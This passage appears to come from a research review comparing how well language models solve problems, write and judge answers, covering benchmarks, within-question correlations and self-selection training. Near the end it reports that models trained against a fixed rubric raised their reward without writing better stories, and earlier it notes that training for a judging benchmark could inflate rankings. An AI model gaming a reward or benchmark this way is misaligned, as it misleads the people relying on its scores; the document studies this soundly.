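| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The published table seems to swap Llama's solving scores for maths and reasoning, because the percentages fit the number of questions only the other way round. The maths figure here is the corrected one.)

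The four models rank in the same order overall at solving and judging. But four is a very small sample, and the judging scores of Llama and GPT-4o differ by only one pair out of 350.

The two overall scores are also close for each model, but they are not directly comparable. A judge had to pick the right response in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%, whereas guessing would solve almost none of the coding problems. The researchers also kept only questions on which GPT-4o, which wrote all the responses, had produced both a right and a wrong one. This excluded questions that GPT-4o always or never solved, which kept its solving score away from both extremes.

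The differences between subjects are more informative. All four models solved more coding problems than they judged correctly, and Gemini's judging accuracy of 26.2% is about what random guessing would give. In maths, all four were more accurate at judging than at solving, although Llama's gap was less than two points. The researchers conclude that code is harder to evaluate and that logical errors in maths are easier to spot. One likely reason is that a judge can check a mathematical solution line by line, whereas a bug may matter only for an unusual input that the judge has to think of. The size of each gap is uncertain because the test had only 42 coding and 56 maths questions, but the coding gap is at least 14 points for every model.

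### Similar solvers, different graders

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *MR-GSM8K*. They had a small model write solutions to 2,999 original and modified problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. About half the solutions were wrong. The models being tested then had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, find the first wrong step and explain the mistake. A weighted score combines the three tasks.

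DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved GSM8K problems nearly as well as GPT-4, but as graders they scored 29.8 and 23.5, against 50.5 for GPT-4-Turbo. Model size was also a poor predictor of grading scores. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 22.9, while Qwen1.5-72B scored 20.9.

Much of this gap appears even in the right-or-wrong verdicts alone. GPT-4-Turbo accepted 69.5% of the correct solutions and rejected 91.8% of the wrong ones, an average of 81%. Claude 3 Sonnet was much stricter, accepting 35.1% and rejecting 89.8%, for an average of 62%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made Claude lenient, and it then accepted 88.4% and rejected 44.8%. Its average rose only to 67%, while GPT-4-Turbo's rose to 84%. Strictness therefore depends heavily on the prompt, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4-Turbo graded better.

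A more likely explanation is that GSM8K had become too easy to separate the best solvers. Two models can both solve nearly every school problem even if one is a much better mathematician, and grading someone else's reasoning may reveal the difference. If so, an easy solving test is a poor guide to judging ability, and a harder solving test might have ranked the models in the same order as the grading test did.

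MetaMath-70B and WizardMath-7B, which were trained specifically for mathematics, scored only 0.0 and 0.2 as graders. Zeng and colleagues found that these models couldn't follow the grading instructions and tended to go back to answering the question. The scores therefore show that narrow training can leave a model unable to do the grading task. They are limited evidence that a model can generate well but judge poorly, because they don't measure how well such a model could recognise a mistake if it understood the task. Later general models did much better. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports 55.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, above GPT-4-Turbo's original score.

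An easy judging test can hide differences between models, just as an easy solving test can. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small models as judges, and most of those above 3 billion parameters scored above 95% when judging GSM8K solutions. In one setting, the best five were within about a point of each other. The solutions came from two models that were right 82% and 95% of the time, so a judge that accepted every solution would score about 89%.

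In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting results by testing 11 models on several datasets. On GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, better solvers generally judged better, and judging didn't fall behind solving as it had for Zeng and colleagues. They think this is because their judges only had to call an answer correct or incorrect. The relationship was weaker on Chatbot Arena and parts of MT-Bench, but those results don't bear on writing ability, because the "answer" being judged was itself a verdict on which of two responses was better.

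Differences in problem difficulty explain much of the conflict. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve more than 4,000 problems and judge one another's solutions. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with a model's ability to solve problems. On easy problems it hardly varied, and on hard ones the relationship was nonlinear. A study that uses only very easy problems can therefore miss a link that is clear on harder ones.

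### General capability or a direct link

Larger models with more and better training tend to be better at most tasks, so any two abilities are likely to correlate across a mixed group of models, even if neither affects the other. IFEval's close match with Chatbot Arena may be an example, since few visitors to the site are testing whether a model follows formatting rules.

General tests can also predict judging accuracy. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judging accuracy on three benchmarks with scores on a general leaderboard that has no judging task. Across 12 models the linear correlation was 0.96, or 0.89 without three closely related models. The leaderboard is for models that make quick decisions, a task that may resemble judging more than essay writing does, so the result doesn't prove that general capability explains the correlation. But it shows that writing scores aren't the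 only ones that correlate highly with judging accuracy. General capability could also explain the correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between task accuracy and judging accuracy in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025).

Judging may also depend on generating more directly. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge that has no reference answer as working out its own answer and comparing it with the response. If such a judge can solve 60% of questions and accepts only answers that match its own, it will accept about 60% of correct answers. Because solving is a step in this kind of judging, a better solver should be a better judge. The model applies to questions that have a single answer and are judged without written criteria or outside evidence. It can't explain the AlignEval results, because most open-ended prompts have no single answer to match.

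Both explanations predict that stronger models will usually judge better, so ranking models by strength and judging accuracy can't show which explanation is right. Only the direct link implies that a model should judge answers to a question more accurately when it can solve that question itself. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's judging accuracy on questions it can solve with its accuracy on questions it can't.

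General capability doesn't predict every kind of judging equally well. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests seven judges on pairs in which one response has a planted flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest general model, came last at spotting omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. The rank correlation between general capability and spotting omissions was −0.27. This part of the test had only 50 items for each type of flaw, and the judges' scores for omissions were within 10 points of each other, so most of the order could be chance. Claude had also written the flawed responses. But the same pattern had appeared in an earlier set written by a model from another family, which makes it harder to dismiss.

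### Models of similar strength

A high correlation between writing and judging across a wide range of models is weak evidence of a correlation among models close in strength. Suppose eight models, numbered from the best writer to the worst, rank in this order as judges: 2, 4, 1, 3, 6, 8, 5, 7. The four better writers are also the four better judges, and the rank correlation is 0.76. But the correlation is zero within the top four and within the bottom four, so knowing which of the top four writes best wouldn't help anyone find the best judge among them.

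Liu and colleagues' data have a similar pattern. Across all 23 models, the correlation between the win rate GPT-4o assigned on Arena-Hard and the AlignEval score with GPT-4o labels is 0.89. It falls to 0.39 for the ten models that rank highest in Chatbot Arena. For the other thirteen it is 0.96, but their win rates vary much more, from 18% to 60%, compared with 55% to 69% for the top ten. Using Chatbot Arena instead of GPT-4o to rank the models as writers gives nearly the same result, with the correlation falling from 0.86 across all the models to 0.36 among the top ten.

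Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the second-highest win rate of the top ten but ranks eighth as a judge by GPT-4o's labels. Qwen 2.5 72B ranks lowest of the ten in Chatbot Arena but third as a judge. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and 0.39 is consistent with a true value anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.8. It would still be a mistake to apply 0.97, or even 0.89, to a choice between leading models. A developer looking for a judge usually faces that choice and would do better to test the candidates as judges.

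### Training a model to judge

The two rankings may also diverge once developers start training models for AlignEval. Liu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model to act as a judge could raise its place on the benchmark without making it much better at responding to people. AlignEval can substitute for testing writing only while models acquire the two skills in roughly the usual proportions.

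Results in *JudgeBench* suggest that such training would work. A judge that the company Skywork fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4%, while the ordinary Llama model scored 40.9%, although the two may not have used the same judging prompt. Skywork also turned Llama 3.1 8B into a scalar reward model, which can judge responses but can't write them. It scored 62.3%, though that score isn't directly comparable with the other two because a reward model would score 50% by guessing.

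Liu and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that if writing and judging stay linked during training, a model that improves as a writer could also supervise its own training better. The same problem affects this idea, because their experiments compare finished models, most of which differ in size, data and training method. To test it, researchers would have to follow one model through training and measure both abilities as it changes.

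Liu and colleagues recommend using IFEval alongside AlignEval, so that a model also has to produce responses that follow instructions. They accept that this only reduces the risk. A developer could still train a model for both tests, and neither measures whether the model's advice is sound or its explanations are clear.

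## Comparisons on the same question: does a model judge best what it can answer?

A model usually judges answers to a question somewhat more accurately if it can answer the question itself. But this link is much weaker than the high correlations across models, such as those in AlignEval, might suggest. Models often misjudge answers to questions they can answer, and sometimes recognise a right answer they can't produce.

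### Measuring the link one question at a time

Lin and colleagues had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then decide whether another model's answer to each question was correct. They used 100 questions per task and took answers from three weaker models, so each judge gave 300 verdicts per task. For each verdict, they recorded three variables as 1 (yes) or 0 (no): whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the answer it judged was correct (A).

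The plain correlation between G and J is misleading if the judge tends to say "correct". A judge that approves every answer is right on exactly the questions that the other model solved. Most of these are easy questions that the judge can usually solve too, so G and J correlate even though the judge doesn't use what it knows. All 11 judges leaned this way on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, calling answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than the answers were correct.

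To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between G and J with A held fixed:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)].

Here r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and the product r(G,A) × r(J,A) is the correlation that A alone would produce. If r(G,J) is 0.40, r(G,A) is 0.40 and r(J,A) is 0.50, A alone would produce a correlation of 0.20. Dividing the remaining 0.20 by the square root, 0.79, gives a partial correlation of 0.25.

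The main results cover 11 judges on three datasets, or 33 combinations. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of them and never above 0.5. MMLU-Pro is the most informative dataset because it has 1,400 questions and the models fail a fair number of them. All 11 partial correlations on it are between 0.13 and 0.29. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to generate.

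### What a low correlation can hide

That conclusion is too strong, because correlations between yes-or-no variables can look small when the difference behind them is large. Suppose a model solves 70% of the questions. It judges 86% of answers correctly on the questions it solves and 66% on the rest, which makes 80% overall. Someone deciding when to trust this judge would care about a gap of 20 points, but the correlation between G and J is only 0.23. In general,

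correlation = gap × √[g(1 − g) / (j(1 − j))],

where g is the share of questions the model solves and j is the share of its verdicts that are right. When the two shares are similar, the correlation is close to the gap itself, so 0.25 corresponds to a difference of roughly 25 percentage points.

The correlation can't reach 1 unless g and j are equal. If a model solves 90% of the questions and judges 80% correctly, the correlation is at most 0.67, which it reaches only if the model misjudges every question it can't solve.

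The best models fail so few of the school-level problems in GSM8K that a handful of verdicts can determine the correlation. On one harder variant of GSM8K, Mistral Medium 3 answered every question correctly, which left no unsolved questions to compare. The correlation is undefined in that case, but Lin and colleagues list it as zero.

The bias towards saying "correct" also weakens the link between solving a question and judging answers to it. A judge that approves nearly everything is right about most correct answers and wrong about most incorrect ones, whether or not it can solve the question. Holding A fixed doesn't remove this problem, because the judge's verdicts still vary too little to reflect its own knowledge. The bias is clearest on MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had solved and the other model had got wrong. The judges' F1 scores on these questions ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, so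 many of them regularly approved wrong answers to questions they could answer.

Luck also lowers the correlation. If the judge and the other model make different mistakes on a question, a judge that relies entirely on its own answer will correctly reject the other model's answer.

Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. Some questions are hard for any model both to solve and to judge, so even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that a judge uses its own solution. Holding A fixed removes part of this effect, because the weaker model also fails hard questions more often. A better test would be whether a judge's own success on a question predicts its verdict better than the success of an equally able model does.

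### Why the rankings can still agree

A weak link within each model is compatible with a strong correlation across models. Suppose model X answers 90% of questions correctly and judges 90% correctly, while model Y answers 50% and judges 60%. Suppose also that within each model, judging is completely independent of answering. For 100 questions each, the counts are:

| | Solved, judged right | Solved, judged wrong | Not solved, judged right | Not solved, judged wrong |
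|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Model Y | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Model X judges 90% of answers correctly, both on questions it solved (81 of 90) and on questions it didn't (9 of 10). Model Y judges 60% correctly in both cases. Within each model, the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is therefore zero, yet X is better than Y at both solving and judging. With a range of models between X and Y, the correlation across models could be close to 1.

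Combining the two sets of results would also create a false link between solving a question and judging it correctly. In the pooled data, the verdict is right on 111 of the 140 solved questions (79%) and 39 of the 60 unsolved ones (65%). This 14-point gap appears only because most of the solved questions come from the better judge.

So even when a developer picks a strong model as the judge, the model's ability to answer a particular question is only a modest reason to trust its verdict on that question.

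### Wrong verdicts on solvable questions

Comparing two responses avoids the bias towards saying "correct", since the judge must reject one of them. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested general models and specialised judges on pairs from PPE's correctness half, each with one right and one wrong response, and also had each model solve the questions. On average across three subject sets, the judges picked the wrong response on 14% to 37% of the questions they had solved.

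Those error rates don't show whether solving a question helped, because that depends on how the judges did on the questions they hadn't solved. The published scores allow an estimate. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.7% of the questions. It judged 75.5% of those correctly and 70.9% of all questions, so it must have judged about 59% of the unsolved ones correctly. The same calculation for all four general models gives these judging accuracies, in per cent:

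| Judge | MMLU-Pro, solved | MMLU-Pro, unsolved | MATH, solved | MATH, unsolved | GPQA, solved | GPQA, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 57 | 66 | 68 | 56 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72 | 50 | 85 | 72 | 53 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | 59 | 75 | 68 | 63 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83 | 60 | 93 | 94 | 76 | 42 |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA's science questions, every model judged more accurately when it had solved the question, by 7 to 34 points. On MATH, two models were no more accurate on questions they had solved, though one had fewer than 50 unsolved questions. The gaps range from about zero to 0.32 when converted into correlations. This range is close to the one on MMLU-Pro in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, though the judging task was different.

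Two of the figures for unsolved GPQA questions are well below the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that reaches the same wrong answer as the rejected response tends to prefer that response. Some outputs may also have contained no usable verdict, since the smaller DeepSeek model scored 46% on GPQA overall.

Sun and colleagues give an example of a model that can solve a problem but fails to use that ability when judging answers to it. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly by itself, but as a judge it approved a response that gave the point as (2, 2) and criticised the one that gave (8, 2).

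Not every such case means that the model failed to apply its knowledge. The models' outputs were partly random, so some questions count as solved only because the model was lucky, and it might have failed on a second attempt.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) provides similar evidence from revising responses instead of solving problems. It divides queries by whether a model could repair a corrupted response without user feedback. The same model then judged pairs of revisions by a smaller model, one written with feedback and one without. Its accuracy was 15.5 points lower on the queries where it could not repair the response without feedback.

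### Giving the judge its own answer

Lin and colleagues tried to strengthen the link by having the judge answer the question first, then including that answer in the judging prompt as a reference. The ordinary prompt already told judges to solve the question before giving a verdict. With the reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases.

Judges became much better at catching mistakes on questions they could answer. When the judge had solved an MMLU-Pro question and the other model hadn't, F1 scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.97. But verdicts got worse on questions the judge had answered wrongly. For example, if Leo has 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie, he has 17 left. A judge that miscalculated and got 16 will now compare the correct answer with 16 and reject it.

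A higher correlation therefore doesn't mean the judge is more accurate. Take the earlier model that solves 70% of questions and judges 86% correctly when it can solve them and 66% when it can't. If the reference changes its judging accuracy to 95% and 45%, overall accuracy stays at 80%, while the correlation rises from 0.23 to 0.57. The method helps only if the judge solves enough of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, judges did better with the reference once they could solve more than about 50% of the questions themselves, though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

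Giving the judge a correct reference answer helps far more reliably. When Sun and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 60–64% to about 83% for the two 7-billion-parameter general models, and from 67–79% to about 94% for the two larger ones. They see this as evidence that a judge's problem-solving ability limits its accuracy. Solving the problem was not the smaller judges' only difficulty, though, since they still picked the wrong response about one time in six when given the answer.

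*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow a reference answer when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The study swapped in different reference answers, some implausible, so the result may overstate the problem with ordinary answer keys. A judge's own answer will seldom conflict with what the judge learned in training, but for the same reason it can't correct the judge's mistaken beliefs.

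Training can also connect the two skills. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each question before judging, and rewarded it separately for a good solution and a correct verdict. Among the questions it solved, the share it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict lowered the share to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. Rewarding good solutions therefore improved judging only when the training also rewarded correct verdicts.

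### Whether models endorse what they wrote

Another way to compare answering and judging on the same question is to ask a model whether its own answer is right. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's verdict matched what it had generated.

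A model that always labels answers "correct" would appear perfectly consistent, so the researchers randomised the task. In some tests, they asked the model for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, and counted its verdict as consistent if it matched the request. In others, they showed the model its answer and an alternative in random order. A model that always gives the same verdict then scores about 50%.

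GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time, GPT-4 75.8% and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on factual questions but only 62.0% on arithmetic puzzles that required planning. All these models are now old, so the work is mainly valuable for its method.

Inconsistency between a model's answers and its judgements can be a good sign. In one of the puzzles, the model had to change a single number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the result would be 52. It proposed 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 = 52, then correctly judged this to be false, since the sum is 61.

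Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs of answers and verdicts. Without any labelled data, this raised consistency from 60% to 93%, answer quality by 16% and verdict accuracy by 6.3%. A plausible reason is that an answer which passes the model's own check is more likely to be correct, so keeping only consistent pairs removed many bad examples.

Later work suggests that a judge's approval of an answer depends less on who wrote it than on whether the judge can see the reasoning behind it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged their own answers immediately after writing them. Their approval rates were similar to those of the same models acting as outside judges who could see the reasoning, and very different from those of judges who couldn't. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own responses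 over other models', is a separate matter.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that when models judged programming test cases they had written themselves, most of their errors were wrong cases that they called correct. This looks like self-endorsement but may be simple leniency. Leniency could also explain why QwQ-32B correctly judged up to 90% of the official test cases, since all of those were valid and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

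### Agreement across all possible answers

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly a model favours each of many candidate answers when generating and when judging, because checking only the answer a model gives leaves out the others it might have to judge. The generating score is the log-odds of the answer's first token, log[*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the token's probability. The judging score is calculated by asking the model whether the answer is right and taking log[*P*(Yes) / *P*(No)]. The two scores should be highly correlated if the model is consistent.

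Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answered "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was the model's most likely continuation, but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

The mismatch about olives is a contradiction, but the one about poodles may not be. People usually call a poodle a dog rather than a mammal, so a model can know that both are true and still prefer the usual word. A perfect correlation would require the model to doubt true statements just because they are unusual.

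On questions about categories like these, Gemma's correlation was 0.76 across all candidates, but only 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. The overall figure is higher because correct answers tend to score higher on both measures. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions for which the researchers had only correct answers, the correlation was 0.19.

RankAlign also introduces a training method of the same name, which takes two question–answer pairs and trains the model to give a higher probability of "Yes" to whichever answer it was more likely to generate. This raised the correlation by an average of about 0.32, but it sometimes made the model considerably less accurate at both judging and generating. On TriviaQA, the share of correct answers that Gemma accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and the model became much worse at ranking correct answers near the top when generating.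 The Llama models lost little of their ability to generate.

### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, proposed that generative models can produce expert-looking work without understanding it as well as a person with the same skill would. The researchers tested this by comparing models with people at producing a response and at picking the right one from several options, and by asking models questions about text the models had written.

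On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at generating and worse at selecting, and both did on seven. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy was high in both cases. The models also often made mistakes when answering questions about their own text, and people who read the same text answered more accurately.

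These results compare models with people, so they don't show that models judge worse than they generate in absolute terms. The human comparison is also indirect, because crowdworkers did the selection tasks while the human responses came from the original datasets. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the same person could both generate and judge. For images, the researchers used one model to generate and others to judge, so the results can't show how the two abilities relate within a model.

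### Facts that a model can confirm but not recall

Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. The models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them, which helps explain why the link between answering and judging is weak on single questions. The gap between verifying and recalling usually closed as training continued and the models learned to state the facts, although Phi-4 Mini kept one throughout.

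Further training on unrelated facts could bring the gap back. The models' ability to recall the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually. Larger models kept more of the ability to verify. A model can therefore lose the ability to state a fact and still judge it well.

Updating a fact produced the opposite problem. The researchers replaced the original answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but when judging, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. No training sentence indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

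Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify but not recall some better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. They never managed both for lottery numbers. More reasoning made little difference to recall or overall verification.

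The middle stage has practical uses. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right, GPT 5.4 will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time, assuming its verdicts on the two scores are independent. In the remaining cases, it will accept both or neither.

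The models also had trouble with facts that change often. When shown the wrong song for a position in the Billboard Hot 100, they were less likely to detect the mistake if the song had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. This resembles the effect of updating in the training experiments, though a song from a neighbouring week is also a more plausible wrong answer.

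### Judging items and listing them

When a question has many right answers, a model can recognise each one but still fail to list them all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one test, the model judged each word separately. In the other, it listed all the words that fit, without reasoning first. Since the words were in the prompt, listing required no extra knowledge.

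Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. With lists of whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", it judged perfectly but scored 0.79 when listing. Smaller models from the same family also judged better than they listed.

The comparison favours judging in one respect, because the model judged each item in a separate prompt but had to produce the whole list in one go. Two results suggest that listing everything at once caused much of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues asked for a short program that applied the rule, the models' programs scored about 0.99. When GPT-5.1 could reason before listing, the gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01.

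Models' weakness at writing tests for computer programs was harder to fix. Qwen2.5 models judged whether programs were correct with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. But only 19–42% of the correct programs passed the test suites these models wrote for the same problems, while at least 94% of the incorrect ones failed. Reasoning narrowed the gap for Claude Opus but didn't help GPT-5.1.

Most of the bad suites failed because the model had miscalculated what a correct program should output. For one set of suites, the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with those of a program known to be correct. The share of suites that accepted the correct program rose from 21% to 69%, and the suites that accepted it still rejected about 95% of incorrect programs. The model had chosen useful test inputs but often couldn't work out the right outputs.

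Omissions are also hard to catch afterwards. Models reviewing an answer key noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check each item on a list, but it can find a missing item only by thinking of it. When developers use the key for training, a model gets no reward for a correct answer that the key omits. When Chen and colleagues trained models with incomplete keys, accuracy on the word-list task was 1.9 points lower than with complete keys. On a synonym task, it was 18.5 points lower than with keys from a dictionary database, though the database also leaves out some valid synonyms.

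## Models judging their own responses

Developers often have a model write several responses and then choose the best one. This works if the model can tell its better attempts from its worse ones, even if it is a poor judge of other models' work. When a model compares its own response with another model's, it may favour its own. That preference could be bias, a sound judgement or an unbiased error, and the three are hard to tell apart.

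### How accurate the judge has to be

The selection gain, or how much better a model's chosen response is than a single sample, is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model writes two answers to a question, each correct with probability *p*. Both are correct with probability p², and then either choice is right. With probability 2p(1 − p) the pair is mixed, meaning exactly one answer is correct. If the model picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability *a*, its selected answer is correct with probability

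p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

With p = 0.5 and a = 0.7, this is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, which is 10 points better than a single answer. Subtracting p gives

selection gain = 2p(1 − p)(a − ½).

This is the right-or-wrong case of the formula from Motwani and colleagues, so the judge only has to choose correctly more than half the time to raise accuracy. In the same example, a perfect judge would raise accuracy to 75%, and a judge with a = 0.4 would lower it to 45%.

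The gain also depends on how often the pairs are mixed. With a = 0.7, it falls from 10 points at p = 0.5 to 3.6 points at p = 0.9, so the gain can shrink as a model gets better at answering, even if its judging doesn't get worse. Average accuracy alone doesn't determine the gain. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, but it never produces a mixed pair, so even a perfect judge would not raise its accuracy.

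### How the gain varies with scale and task

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gain for Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pre-trained. For each question, a model wrote 128 responses and checked each one once. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the responses that passed the check with the accuracy of all 128.

On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from most ways of checking their own responses, but larger models gained, especially when they reasoned before giving a score. The absolute gain showed no clear trend with scale, but the relative gain (the gain divided by the room for improvement) rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training.

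That rise doesn't prove that larger models judge better. In the two-sample formula, the relative gain is 2p(a − ½). If a stays at 0.7, the gain grows from 0.20 at p = 0.5 to 0.36 at p = 0.9 only because the model answers better. The relative gain from filtering 128 responses also grows with p if the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers stay constant.

Song and colleagues got better evidence by swapping the judges. When they used larger models to check the same responses, the gain increased, so the larger models were better judges. The gain fell when they kept the judge fixed and used stronger models to write the responses. They think this is because stronger models' errors are harder to detect, though stronger models also leave fewer errors to remove.

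On trivia, Qwen2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers added less than one percentage point. This is compatible with the finding by Davidson and colleagues that models can verify some facts they can't recall. A model that can't recall a fact will seldom include the right answer among its samples, so filtering usually has no right answer to select. The model is also likely to judge its own wrong answers plausible.

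Checking a finished sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, so models should benefit from filtering their own answers. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% in a single attempt, and filtering added 17 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, which suggests that a model may be unable to check an answer even when checking is easy in theory. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had probably seen few examples of checking sudoku grids in training.

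Combining different checks also helped. Qwen2 1.5B gained 5.3 points when it checked answers by its probability of calling them correct, 2.8 points when it reasoned about them before scoring them, and 7.7 points when answers had to pass both checks.

Song and colleagues also trained models on the responses that passed, then repeated the process with the new models. For Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gain on school mathematics shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to produce a right answer when given a few attempts but less likely when given many, which suggests that they had stopped writing some of the rarer correct answers. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than selection could explain because they had learned to put answers in the required format, so some of their gain didn't reflect better mathematics.

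### Choosing between stories

Motwani and colleagues measured the selection gain for short fiction, which has no answer key. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair of them, and selected the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the selected story with five others that the same Qwen model had written for the prompt.

For both models, the selected story won more than half of these comparisons, even when the model had chosen between only two. The win rate rose with the number of stories, and it was higher for the 8B model at every number tested. This could be because the 8B model is the better judge or because its stories vary more in quality, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The experiment also relies on GPT-5.2's judgments, so if Qwen and GPT-5.2 both prefer ornate prose, for example, choosing ornate stories would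 count as a gain.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The judge applied one criterion at a time, starting with whether the story followed the prompt. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added another criterion, such as plot or dialogue, and gave it half the total weight. There were 13 criteria in all.

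Three professional annotators then compared stories by the trained and untrained models on 500 prompts and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38% of the pairs, so they were mostly responding to the same differences between the stories.

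This is good evidence that a model can learn to write better from its own judgements. But some of the information came from the researchers, who wrote the 13 criteria. The size of the measured improvement also depends on which model judges it. On another writing benchmark, the trained model's win rate was 69% with GPT-5.2 as judge and 59% with Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why fixed rubrics stopped working

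The usual alternative is to give the judge a complete list of criteria, called a rubric, and have it score each story against all of them throughout training. When Motwani and colleagues tried this, the reward kept climbing towards its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model levelled off at roughly 55–65% within a few hundred steps. The model had learned to raise its score without improving its stories, which became more repetitive and in some cases contained stray characters in the middle of sentences.

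In a narrower test that shows how this can happen, the researchers trained each model on a single criterion. Each model's performance on its criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

The fixed rubric was only part of the problem, as these win rates against the untrained model show:

| How the judge rewarded stories | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
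|---|---|---|
| Score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparison of pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Adding the criteria gradually made little difference to the win rate, and since each test run used only 40 pairs of stories, the gap between 69.6% and 73.9% could be chance. The gradual schedule helped keep the model's output varied, though, which should matter more in longer training. The order of the criteria seems unimportant, because three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

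For health questions, by contrast, scoring responses individually worked almost as well as comparing pairs. When criteria were added gradually, scoring raised results on a medical benchmark by 13.4%, and comparing pairs raised them by 14.6%. Scoring against the fixed rubric raised them by 8.3%. Many of the health criteria are easy to check, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, so the judge can score them reliably without a second response for comparison.

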